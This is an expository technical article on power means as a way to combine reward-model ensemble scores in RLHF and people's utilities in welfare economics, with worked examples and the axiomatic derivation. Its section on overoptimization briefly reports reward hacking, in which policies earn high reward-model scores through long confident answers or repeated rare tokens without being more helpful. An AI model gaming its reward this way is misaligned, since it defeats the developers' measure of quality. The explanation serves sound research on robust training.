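# Power means for combining reward models and people's preferences

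## Why several scores must become one

A power mean is a kind of average that turns a list of positive numbers into one number between the lowest and the highest. The exponent p sets how much the low numbers count. At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest number on the list.

Welfare theorists use power means, a family of averages, to rate how well an outcome serves a group of people. Machine learning researchers also use the two best-known members of the family, the plain average and the minimum, to combine the scores of several reward models (models that grade a language model's answers during training). The two tasks differ because people can want different things without being mistaken, but reward models that grade the same answer differently cannot all be right. Both tasks arise in a training method called reinforcement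 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Training a language model on a learned score

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses these preferences to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it among several stages that follow a model's initial training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly shapes style and the subtler qualities that no program can check.

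Starting from a model that already follows instructions, the method has two steps. In the first, annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

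P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently, that minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

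The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and a score of 10 is not "twice" a score of 5. This is harmless if we only rank responses by a single model's score, but it matters a lot for formulas that need positive numbers, such as the power mean.

The second step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule π that gives each response a probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the standard objective as

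maximize, over π: E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second, the KL penalty, discourages moves away from the starting model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows large when the new policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

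For a fixed reward model this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ).

Each extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(1/τ). With τ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. A small mistake in the score can therefore change behaviour greatly.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimize the same score. It draws n responses from the model without retraining it, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The standard formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n measures how far the selected responses have moved from the starting model. This distance grows slowly, from about 1.8 at n = 16 to about 10 at n = 60,000.

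Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both need a single number for each response. Best-of-n keeps the top-ranked response, and reinforcement learning makes a response more or less likely depending on the size of its reward. Suppose two graders give one response the scores (8, 3) and another (5, 5). Neither response ranks higher until someone decides how to combine the scores. The choice would be easy if one response scored higher with both graders, but graders often disagree about which response is better, and any method of choosing then amounts to weighing their scores against each other.

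### What optimization does to an imperfect score

Training a single reward model would avoid the need to combine scores, but its score is only an estimate. The score is r = u + e, where u is the response's true quality and e is the model's error. Optimization selects responses with high r, and r can be high because either u or e is high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, then the true quality one should expect from a response with a given score is

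E[u | r] = E[u] + (r − E[u] − E[e]) · Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e)).

If the errors average zero and vary as much as quality does, a response that scores four points above average is, in expectation, only two points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but increasing it still raises expected quality.

The problem is worse when the errors are less well behaved, and there is good reason to expect this. A reward model learns from responses like those annotators saw, but training then shifts the policy towards other responses, some of which were rare or absent in that data. Liu and colleagues stress that accuracy on familiar responses does not guarantee accuracy on new ones. Lambert's examples of what goes wrong include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that score well because of a quirk in the reward model.

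Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may earn high scores on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

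Observing overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of responses, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead treated the output of a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold score, as the truth. They used this gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They could then optimize a proxy and check the gold score at any point. The design is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, pair a gold model of 70 billion parameters with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Because the gold model is also a reward model, its scores can differ from human judgement, and the experiment treats them as correct even when they do.

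The KL penalty limits overoptimization by keeping the policy near its starting point. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the reward model is reliable where the policy is heading. A second reward model might help show where the first is unreliable.

### Estimates of one quality, and the utilities of many people

A reward-model ensemble supplies the second opinion. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, and with it the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the data. Disagreement among such models cannot reflect a difference in values, because they all learned from the same labels. It comes from accidents of fitting, and so it is a sign that at least one of them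 is wrong about the response in question. (Agreement is weaker evidence, since five models can make the same mistake.)

A response can also have several scores because it has to please several people. Each score is then a utility, a number for how good the response is for one person or in that person's judgment. If one user wants blunt advice and another wants reassurance, their utilities for the same reply will differ, and studying the reply further won't remove the difference.

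As Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), standard RLHF treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting labels as noisy readings of one shared truth. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that gives each annotator a reliability β and replaces the Bradley–Terry probability with σ(β(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))). An annotator who often departs from the common ranking then gets a low β. The model can represent this person as careless, or as perverse if β is negative, but not as someone who carefully and consistently wants something else.

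Coste and colleagues also treat disagreement as random noise in their experiments. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, so the researchers imitated this by randomly flipping a quarter of the labels in one of their datasets. This is a sensible way to test robustness to noise, but random flips don't reproduce the way real disagreement often follows culture and background.

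One often cannot tell from the labels which kind of disagreement is present. Halpern and colleagues compare a population in which everybody is indifferent between two responses with one that divides evenly into strong supporters of each. With a single comparison from each person, both populations yield a fifty-fifty split, so they can't be told apart.

A reward model trained on pooled labels has already combined people's preferences, whether or not its developers meant it to. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score. This score comes from an old voting rule and here amounts to the share of comparisons a response would win against randomly drawn alternatives. An ensemble of five models trained on those labels therefore gives five estimates of the same compromise between people's preferences.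 Taking the lowest of the five may guard against misjudging that compromise, but it doesn't help a person whom the compromise serves badly.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, divide the task into generalizing a set of preferences to new outputs and deciding how to aggregate preferences across people. They observe that RLHF research has worked almost entirely on generalization. For aggregation, they turn to social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, whose principles apply even when there is no correct answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) takes the same view and also asks which people should give feedback in the first place.

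### One list, read in two ways

Suppose first that the list (10, 10, 10, 1) holds four reward models' estimates of the quality of one response, on a common scale. If the response came straight from the starting model, the natural guess is that the 1 is mistaken, and a statistician might reasonably discard it. If the response came out of a long training run that pushed these same scores up, the 10s are more suspect, because training favours responses that the models overrate, and the fourth model may be the only one that doesn't overrate this one. In either case the response has a true quality, and asking enough people to judge it would help a lot in discovering what that is.

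Now suppose the same four numbers are the utilities of four people, and all of them are accurate. The fourth person's complaint is the same however the response was produced, and discarding the 1 as an outlier would leave that person out. The system might also be able to give the fourth person a different response, a remedy that has no counterpart in the ensemble.

A second response scores (7, 7, 7, 7), for an average of 7, against 7.75 for the first. If the scores are people's utilities, moving from the first response to the second takes 3 from each of three people and gives 6 to the one who had least. One may think that worth doing even though the total falls, because the gains of three people do not make up for the loss of a fourth. That reasoning does not apply to an ensemble, because a reward model is not harmed by returning a 1. For an ensemble, the case for the second response has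 to rest on risk. A dependable 7 may be better than a response whose true quality might be 10 or 1, depending on how likely each is and how much harm a bad response would do.

For people, the rule that settles such comparisons is called a social welfare function. *Optimal Voting* (2026) defines it as a function that takes the utility each voter would get from an outcome and returns one number for how good the outcome is as a social decision. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) recounts that, in the Bergson–Samuelson tradition of welfare economics, any specific formula requires value judgements. The utilitarian formula adds up the utilities (or averages them, which gives the same ranking for a fixed group). The Rawlsian formula, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the lowest utility.

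Other functions lie in between. Halpern and colleagues imagine one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities, ranks the first higher, because the product for one person from each half is 2 × 2 = 4 with the first response and 3 × 1 = 3 with the second.

We can measure how a rule trades the average against the worst case by finding the equal score for all four people that it ranks level with (10, 10, 10, 1). The average gives 7.75 and the minimum gives 1. The minimum therefore ranks 1.1 for everyone above the original list, even though three people each lose 8.9 and the fourth gains only 0.1. The average may err in the other direction, since it ranks (10.5, 10.5, 10.5, 0.1) above the original. The geometric mean, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does, gives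 about 5.6. Exponents between 1 and minus infinity give scores between 7.75 and 1.

We can also ask what score, if known for certain, would be worth as much as the ensemble's four estimates. But here the answer depends on how reward models go wrong and on how harmful it is to train a policy on an inflated score.

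## The power mean and what its exponent does

Take n positive scores u_1, …, u_n and give each a positive weight w_i, so that the weights add up to 1. For any exponent p other than zero, the power mean is

M_p(u) = (w_1 u_1^p + … + w_n u_n^p)^(1/p).

The power mean raises every score to the power p, takes a weighted average of the results, and then takes the p-th root of that average. The root returns the answer to the original units, so the power mean of four 6s is 6 whatever the exponent, and doubling every score doubles the mean. The weights might reflect the sizes of different groups of people or the track records of different reward models. If there is no reason to favour any person or model, each of the n scores gets a weight of 1/n.

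Someone who only wants to rank outcomes can skip the root. As *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) points out, the outcome with the highest M_p is the one with the largest weighted sum of p-th powers if p is positive, and the one with the smallest sum if p is negative. (The final power 1/p reverses the order in the second case.)

### The special cases

At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted average. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, 1 / (w_1/u_1 + … + w_n/u_n).

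At p = 0 the root 1/p makes no sense, but the formula has a limit. For p close to zero, u_i^p = exp(p log u_i) is approximately 1 + p log u_i. The weighted average of these terms is 1 + p Σ w_i log u_i, and its logarithm is approximately p Σ w_i log u_i. Taking the p-th root divides this logarithm by p, so log M_p tends to Σ w_i log u_i and

M_0(u) = u_1^(w_1) × … × u_n^(w_n).

This is the geometric mean. With equal weights it is the n-th root of the product of the scores.

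For very large p the highest score takes over. Call it h, and let w be its weight. The average of the p-th powers is at least w h^p and at most h^p, so M_p lies between w^(1/p) h and h. As p grows, w^(1/p) tends to 1 and M_p tends to the maximum. The other end of the scale follows from an identity that Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, calls a duality law:

M_(−p)(u) = 1 / M_p(1/u).

As p grows, the right-hand side tends to one over the largest reciprocal. The smallest score has the largest reciprocal, so M_p tends to the minimum score as p goes to minus infinity.

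Between these ends, M_p rises steadily with p unless all the scores are equal, in which case it never moves. Leinster proves this by differentiating log M_p with respect to p. Writing v_i for u_i^p and V for the weighted average of the v_i, the derivative is

(Σ w_i v_i log v_i − V log V) / (p² V).

The function x log x is convex (it curves upwards), so the average of x log x over several values is at least x log x evaluated at their average. The numerator is therefore never negative, and is zero only when all the scores are equal.

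The exponent matters more when the scores are further apart. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026), which uses power means to combine verdicts on the output of AI systems, works through an example with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. Their harmonic mean is 0.848 and their average is 0.867, a difference too small to justify spending much time on the exponent. When scores are more uneven, the exponent can determine which outcome scores highest.

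### Three lists and three winners

Let A = (10, 10, 10, 1), B = (6, 6, 6, 6) and C = (8, 8, 8, 3), with equal weights. A, the list from the previous section, has the highest average and the lowest minimum. B gives everyone the same value, and C is between A and B in both average and minimum.

| Exponent p | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ (maximum) | 10 | 6 | 8 | A |
| 2 (quadratic mean) | 8.67 | 6 | 7.09 | A |
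| 1 (average) | 7.75 | 6 | 6.75 | A |
| 0.5 | 6.87 | 6 | 6.52 | A |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 5.62 | 6 | 6.26 | C |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 3.08 | 6 | 5.65 | B |
| −2 | 1.97 | 6 | 5.03 | B |
| −10 | 1.15 | 6 | 3.45 | B |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 6 | 3 | B |

A and C tie when 3 × 10^p + 1 = 3 × 8^p + 3^p, which happens near p = 0.3, where both means are about 6.4. C drops to B's level near p = −0.44. C, the compromise, wins only between these two exponents, a fairly narrow band around the geometric mean (p = 0). Lowering p from 0.5 to 0 changes the winner from A to C, but lowering it from −2 to minus infinity doesn't change the order of the three.

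Sorting each list from the lowest score up and comparing the running totals is a quick way to find cases in which no such choice arises. If one list's totals are never lower than the other's, that list ranks at least as high at every exponent at or below 1. The list (7, 7, 7, 7) has running totals of 7, 14, 21 and 28, against 3, 11, 19 and 27 for C, so it beats C at every such exponent, even though three of its four scores are lower. A's totals are 1, 11, 21 and 31, which start below C's and end above them, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the exponent.

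The example also shows why it matters which numbers enter the formula. One can compute a power mean in stages, first within groups and then across them, as long as the exponent stays the same. If A is split into the pairs (10, 10) and (10, 1), their harmonic means are 10 and 1.82, and the harmonic mean of those is 3.08, as in the table. Using ordinary averages within the pairs and the harmonic mean only across them gives 10 and 5.5 for the pairs in A, and 7.10 overall. The same method gives 6.52 for C and leaves B at 6, so A now ranks first. A low exponent across groups does little for a person whose low score has already been averaged with higher scores in the same group.

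### How much each score counts at the margin

To see what the exponent does to a single score, start from M_p^p = Σ w_i u_i^p and differentiate both sides with respect to u_i. This gives p M_p^(p−1) × ∂M_p/∂u_i = p w_i u_i^(p−1), and therefore

∂M_p/∂u_i = w_i (u_i / M_p)^(p−1).

This is the marginal weight of score i, the rate at which the mean rises as that score rises. At p = 1 it equals w_i. When p < 1, the exponent p − 1 is negative, so a score below the mean counts for more than w_i and a score above it counts for less.

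M_p cancels when we compare two scores with equal weights, so their relative marginal effect depends only on p and the ratio of the scores. If one person's score is half another's, it counts 2^(1−p) times as much at the margin, which is twice as much at p = 0, four times as much at p = −1 and 2,048 times as much at p = −10. The fourth score in A is a tenth of the others, so it counts 10 times as much as each of them under the geometric mean and 100 times as much under the harmonic mean.

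Marginal weights describe the effect of small changes, and they fall quickly as a low score improves. In A, the harmonic mean initially rises at a rate of 2.37 points for each point added to the fourth score. Raising that score from 1 to 2 lifts the mean by 1.92, and raising it from 2 to 3 lifts the mean by only 1.32.

If the scores are people's utilities, the marginal weight is how much a small benefit to each person counts, which is a moral judgement. In an ensemble of reward models, it is how strongly training rewards the policy for raising each model's score. With a low exponent, training mostly rewards the policy for raising whichever score is currently lowest. Whether this is wise depends on whether that score is accurate.

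### Inequality aversion and the leaky bucket

Economists call the quantity 1 − p the degree of inequality aversion, ε. In 1970 Tony Atkinson proposed a measure of income inequality based on an explicit welfare function. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969, according to a survey of Atkinson's work by Aaberge et al. (2017). Atkinson asked what income, if everyone received it, would be as good as the actual distribution. This "equally distributed equivalent" is the same device as the equal score that the previous section used to compare rules. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, shows that for Atkinson's welfare function it is a power mean of order 1 − ε. The average has an inequality aversion of 0, the geometric mean of 1 and the harmonic mean of 2.

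Atkinson suggested choosing ε by imagining that we carry money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and asking how much can leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile. In Creedy's example, the richer person has twice the income of the poorer one. With ε = 1, it is enough if 50 cents of each dollar arrive. With ε = 0.2, or p = 0.8, only 13 cents can leak. These limits follow from the marginal weights, which require at least a fraction 1/2^(1−p) of the money to arrive. At p = −10, a judge would accept losing more than 99.9% of it.

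Atkinson's inequality measure is the share of the average that the equivalent falls short by, I = 1 − M_p / mean. Rearranged, this reads

M_p = mean × (1 − I).

At p = 0, A has an inequality of 0.27 and C has 0.07. Moving from A to C lowers the average by 13%, but 1 − I rises enough that the power mean still increases. At p = 0.5, the same move lowers the power mean because an observer less averse to inequality penalizes A less.

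The name doesn't suit an ensemble, where the reason for caution is risk, but the parameter still applies. Creedy notes that Atkinson drew on the economics of risk, where a parameter of the same form measures aversion to risk. For an ensemble, one could treat the four numbers in A as equally likely values of a response's true quality. M_p is then the certain quality that a cautious person would accept in exchange for the gamble, and 1 − p measures their caution. This reading needs its own defence, since the models' scores may not be equally likely to be right.

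### A shortcut through the variance

When the scores lie close together, a power mean is roughly the average minus a penalty for spread. Write each score as u_i = μ(1 + d_i), where μ is the average, so that the d_i average to zero and their squares average to variance/μ². For small d,

(1 + d)^p ≈ 1 + p d + p(p − 1) d² / 2.

Averaging removes the middle term and leaves 1 + p(p − 1) × variance / (2μ²). Taking the p-th root divides the small correction by p, and multiplying by μ gives

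M_p ≈ μ − (1 − p) × variance / (2μ).

*Tipping points in fitness landscape of heterogeneous populations* (2024) derives the case p = 0 in this way. To this order, lowering the exponent by 1 always lowers the mean by variance / (2μ), which is 0.009 for the three verdicts 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. The exact values at exponents 2, 1, 0 and −1 closely match this, at 0.876, 0.867, 0.857 and 0.848.

The formula resembles the uncertainty-weighted rule for ensembles, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the variance from the average score. Here the multiplier is (1 − p) / (2μ), so it shrinks as the average rises.

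The approximation can be badly wrong for uneven lists. A has a variance of 15.2, and at p = 0 the approximation gives it 6.77, while its true geometric mean is 5.62. For C it gives 6.40, while the true value is 6.26, so it wrongly ranks A above C. At p = −10 it gives A a mean of about −3, which is below every score on the list.

One reason is that variance treats high and low outliers alike. The list (5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 14.5) has the same average and variance as A, but its outlier is above the average. Its geometric mean is 7.01. The shortcut gives 6.77 for both lists, which is too low for this one and much too high for A. This is a problem for a rule meant to guard against low scores, because it understates the danger when one score is far below the rest.

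Pasteczka (2014), in *Iterated Quasi-Arithmetic Mean-Type Mappings*, gives a more general formula, with bounds on the error. It covers any mean computed by applying a function f to the scores, averaging the results, and applying the inverse of f. The correction to the average is half the variance times f″/f′, evaluated at the average. For f(x) = x^p, the ratio f″/f′ is (p − 1)/x, which gives the shortcut above. The error bounds involve the average cubed distance of the scores from their average and the squared gap between the two means. For a power mean, both also contain the factor (highest score / lowest score)^|1−p|. At p = −1, that factor is about 2 for the three verdicts and 100 for A. The shortcut is therefore safe only if the scores are close in proportion and the exponent is not far from 1.

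### How close a negative exponent comes to the minimum

For strongly negative exponents, the minimum is the better guide. Let m be the lowest of n equally weighted scores. Every term in the average of u_i^p is positive, so that average is at least m^p / n, the contribution of the lowest score alone. Raising both sides to the power 1/p reverses the inequality, because 1/p is negative. Together with the fact that a mean is never below the lowest score, this gives

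m ≤ M_p ≤ n^(1/|p|) × m.

With five scores and p = −10, the factor is 5^(0.1) ≈ 1.175, so the power mean is at most 17.5% above the minimum. For our four-score lists, the factor is 1.149. A's power mean is 1.149, almost the highest possible for its minimum score, because its three 10s contribute almost nothing.

*Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same argument to show when the minimum can replace a power mean. If p is at or below −n log₂ n, the power mean is at most 2^(1/n) times the minimum. For five people, that threshold is about −11.6, and the power mean exceeds the minimum by at most 15%.

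The bound loosens as the list grows. At p = −10, the power mean of a thousand people's utilities can be almost twice the lowest utility, and with a million people it can be almost four times as high. An exponent that works almost like the minimum for an ensemble of five models is therefore noticeably less strict for a large population. Even with five scores, keeping the bound within 1% of the minimum takes an exponent of about −162, at which point there is little reason not to use the minimum itself.

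*MINT* (2026) grades candidate replies on an "action quotient" and an "emotional quotient", both between 0 and 1, and presents the power mean as the general way to combine the two. Its method uses the limiting case, the minimum, which favors the reply whose lower score is highest. A reply with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 therefore ties with one scoring 0.5 on both, because the minimum depends only on the lower score. Any finite exponent would rank the first reply higher.

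### Scores of zero and scores without limit

So far every score has been positive. If one score is zero and p is positive, its term adds nothing to the sum and the mean stays above zero. The list (10, 10, 10, 0) has M_p = 10 × 0.75^(1/p), which is 7.5 at p = 1, about 5.6 at p = 0.5 and about 0.6 at p = 0.1. At p = 0 the product contains a zero, so the mean is zero. For negative p, 0^p is undefined, but as the fourth score shrinks towards zero, its p-th power grows without limit and the mean approaches zero. Leinster therefore defines the mean as zero there.

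If any one value is zero, the mean is zero for every exponent at or below 0. The lists (10, 10, 10, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) therefore tie, and no improvement for the first three people can break the tie. Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, describes this as a form of "minority rule". Giving the fourth person a small weight doesn't help, because the mean is zero as long as that weight is positive, even if it is one in a million.

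Scores just above zero cause a related difficulty, which is worst near p = 0. If the last score in (10, 10, 10, 0.0001) falls to zero, the average drops by 0.000025, the minimum by 0.0001 and the harmonic mean by 0.0004, but the geometric mean drops from 0.56 to 0. Cousins shows that as a score approaches zero, its marginal weight grows without limit when 0 ≤ p < 1 but levels off when p is negative. At p = −1 with four equal weights, it levels off at 4.

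When the scores are estimates, the exponent affects how much their noise changes the power mean. In a simulation, Cousins gave two groups true average utilities of 0.999 and 0.001, with weights of two thirds and one third, and estimated each from 100 noisy samples. The welfare estimates varied most for exponents near 0 and less as the exponent moved away in either direction. The geometric mean can therefore be the most sensitive to noise when a score is close to zero, even though it looks like a moderate choice. The formula breaks down for negative scores, which reward models can produce. *RVPO* (2026) avoids this problem by taking exponentials of the rewards first.

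With a negative exponent, one very high score can raise the mean only up to a ceiling set by the other scores. If three scores are 5 and the fourth is 1,000, the average is 254 and the geometric mean is about 19, and both grow without limit as the fourth score rises. The harmonic mean, which has an exponent of −1, stays below 6.67 however high the fourth score goes. When the scores represent people, the ceiling prevents one person's enormous gain from outweighing everyone else's situation. In an ensemble of reward models, it limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting one model's errors, but it offers no protection if the policy exploits errors in all of them.

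### Exponents above 1

Above p = 1, high scores count for more than low ones. At p = 2, a small gain for someone with half another's score raises the mean half as much as the same gain for the other person, so taking a point from the worse-off person and giving it to the better-off one raises the mean. C has a quadratic mean of 7.09 and would beat (7, 7, 7, 7), which has a higher average and no low score. At plus infinity, only the best-off person matters. *Optimal Voting* includes this case, which it calls Maximax, only for completeness and says that it largely represents unfairness.

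Exponents above 1 are useful when the numbers measure something bad, such as losses, and the aim is to make the mean small, because they give more weight to high numbers, which belong to the people who fare worst. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) pairs exponents below 1 with utility and exponents above 1 with disutility, since in both cases optimizing the mean favours a more equal distribution. The incentive towards equality is weaker at the ends of these ranges, which are the average (exponent 1) and the two infinite exponents.

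We can restate the running example as losses by subtracting each score from 10. A becomes (0, 0, 0, 9), B becomes (4, 4, 4, 4) and C becomes (2, 2, 2, 7). The average loss is lowest for A, at 2.25. The quadratic mean is lowest for C, at 3.91 against 4 for B and 4.5 for A. The largest loss is lowest for B.

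## The welfare axioms that lead to the power mean

Many formulas besides the power mean turn a list of utilities into one number and give extra weight to the low ones. Welfare economists narrow the choice by stating axioms, conditions that any acceptable social welfare function should meet, and working out which functions meet them all. A fairly short list of axioms leaves only the power means. Most of these axioms are justified on moral grounds, so they support using the formula to combine people's utilities, but they don't automatically support using it to combine the scores of an ensemble of reward models.

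The approach assumes that the value of an outcome depends only on how well off each person is, a view economists call welfarism. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) derive welfarism from two conditions on a rule that can handle any utilities people might have. Two outcomes must be equally good if each person has the same utility in both, and the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on people's utilities in a third. Someone who thinks a broken promise is bad even when nobody is worse off for it will reject the first condition. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out that the utilities need not measure happiness or preference. The same mathematics applies to an index of people's opportunities, or of whatever else an observer thinks should count.

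### Six axioms and their motives

Let W(u) be the welfare of a list of positive utilities u = (u_1, …, u_n), with higher values for better lists.

Monotonicity requires that a gain for someone, at no cost to anyone else, counts as an improvement:

W(u) > W(v) if u_i ≥ v_i for every person and u_i > v_i for at least one.

Economists also call this the strong Pareto principle. A weaker version, the weak Pareto principle, demands an improvement only when everybody gains.

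Symmetry, or anonymity, expresses impartiality. Welfare stays the same if people swap utilities, so W(u_1, u_2, …) = W(u_2, u_1, …), and the same holds for any other reordering.

Continuity requires that if a sequence of lists approaches u, and every list in it is at least as good as v, then u is at least as good as v (and the same with "at most"). D'Aspremont and Gevers motivate this axiom by the worry that slight errors in measuring utilities might otherwise have large effects on the ranking.

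Independence of unconcerned agents concerns people whose utility is the same whichever outcome we choose. Let x and y be two possible lists for the people a decision affects, and let s and t be two possible lists for everybody else. Then

W(x, s) ≥ W(y, s) exactly when W(x, t) ≥ W(y, t).

A choice between two health policies today should presumably not depend on how happy people were in ancient Rome. In a model with birth dates and lengths of life, Blackorby and colleagues need just a much weaker axiom that covers only people like the Romans, whose lives are over and are the same in both outcomes. Independence is also practical because nobody has to measure the utilities of people whom a decision doesn't affect.

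Common-scale invariance says that the unit of measurement shouldn't matter:

W(u) ≥ W(v) exactly when W(cu) ≥ W(cv), for any c > 0.

Rating everyone out of 100 instead of out of 10 then leaves the ranking alone. The factor c is the same for everybody and the zero point stays fixed. (Translation invariance, which lets the zero point move, is a different axiom with different consequences.)

The last axiom is the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Moving utility from a better-off person j to a worse-off person i does no harm, as long as i does not end up above j:

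W(…, u_i + δ, …, u_j − δ, …) ≥ W(u) if δ > 0 and u_i + δ ≤ u_j − δ.

Because the inequality is not strict, the ordinary average satisfies it.

### From independence to a sum

Most of the derivation relies on independence. Suppose three people each have a utility of 5, and raising the third person to 6 would be as good as raising the first to x_1. By independence, x_1 doesn't depend on the second person's utility. If the first person starts at x_1 instead, with the third still at 5, raising the third to 6 is as good as raising the first to some x_2, and so on. The steps from 5 to x_1 and from x_1 to x_2 are worth the same, because each matches the same gain for the third person. For the average, the sequence is 5, 6, 7, 8. For the geometric mean, each step multiplies utility by 1.2, so the sequence is 5, 6, 7.2, 8.64.

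The second person has a ladder too. One of the second person's steps is worth one of the first person's, because both are worth the third person's point. The first two people's contribution to welfare therefore depends only on how many steps they have climbed between them. Starting with a smaller gain than one point gives finer steps, and continuity fills the gaps. The ladder thus defines a function g, with the same number of steps always adding the same amount to g, and welfare ranks lists by

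g(u_1) + g(u_2) + … + g(u_n).

Monotonicity makes g increasing, and symmetry makes it the same for everyone.

This is the Debreu–Gorman theorem, which combines results by the economists Gérard Debreu and William Gorman. In Blackorby and colleagues' version, a ranking for three or more people satisfies continuity, symmetry, monotonicity and independence exactly when it has this additive form. With only two people, independence adds nothing, because if one person's welfare is the same under both options, monotonicity already ranks the options by the other's welfare.

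Blackorby and colleagues describe another way to derive the sum, which also works for two people if the rule covers populations of every size. Independence can be replaced in the theorem by the following condition. If we give everyone in a subgroup the same score, chosen to be just as good for that subgroup as their original utilities, the welfare of the whole population doesn't change. This property lets us compute a power mean in stages.

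### From a common scale to powers

So far g could be almost any increasing function. Common-scale invariance requires the sum of g(c u_i) to rank all lists in the same way as the sum of g(u_i). Two sums of this kind agree on every ranking only if one function is a stretched and shifted copy of the other, so

g(cx) = a(c) g(x) + b(c), with a(c) > 0.

Assume for simplicity that g is smooth. Differentiating with respect to x gives c g′(cx) = a(c) g′(x). Setting x = 1 shows that a(c) = c g′(c) / g′(1), and putting this back into the equation gives

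g′(cx) g′(1) = g′(c) g′(x).

Apart from a constant factor, the value of g′ at a product is the product of its values. The only continuous functions with this property are powers, so g′(x) is proportional to x^(p−1) for some number p. Integrating gives

g(x) = x^p / p for p ≠ 0, and g(x) = log x for p = 0,

up to constants that don't affect the ranking. The division by p keeps g increasing when p is negative.

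The transfer principle then requires p ≤ 1. Moving a little utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one does no harm only if the marginal weight on a person's utility x, which is proportional to x^(p−1), never rises with x.

These axioms determine how W ranks lists of utilities, but not the number it assigns to each list. If we also require W to equal c when everyone has utility c, then W(u) must be the utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as u. This is the power mean M_p.

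### Cousins's version of the theorem

Cousins reaches the same family from weaker axioms and allows groups to have different weights. The earlier paper *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) handled weights with an axiom called weighted additivity, under which welfare depends only on the total weight at each level of utility. Cousins came to think this axiom was contrived and replaced it with two simpler conditions. Welfare must stay the same when groups are reordered along with their weights, and when a group is split into two parts with the same utility, such as a group of weight 0.5 into groups of 0.2 and 0.3. Together, they are equivalent to the old axiom.

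Cousins also weakens the transfer principle. Someone could favour a general trend towards equality and still find the Pigou–Dalton principle too radical, because it applies to every equalizing transfer between any two groups. The weak transfer principle requires only that some transfer from the best-off group to the worst-off, however small, does not lower welfare. Given the other axioms, the weak principle implies the full one. If p is above 1, every such transfer lowers welfare, so a single transfer that doesn't is enough to rule out those exponents, and all the remaining exponents satisfy the full principle.

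The remaining axioms are continuity, independence, monotonicity for positive utilities, and two conditions on scale, M(cu) = c M(u) and M(1, …, 1) = 1. The condition M(1, …, 1) = 1 makes welfare an average rather than a total, which lets us compare populations of different sizes. Cousins's Theorem 3.5 shows that the axioms without any transfer principle imply that M is a power mean with a finite exponent p, and that adding the weak transfer principle restricts p to p ≤ 1 for utilities and p ≥ 1 for losses.

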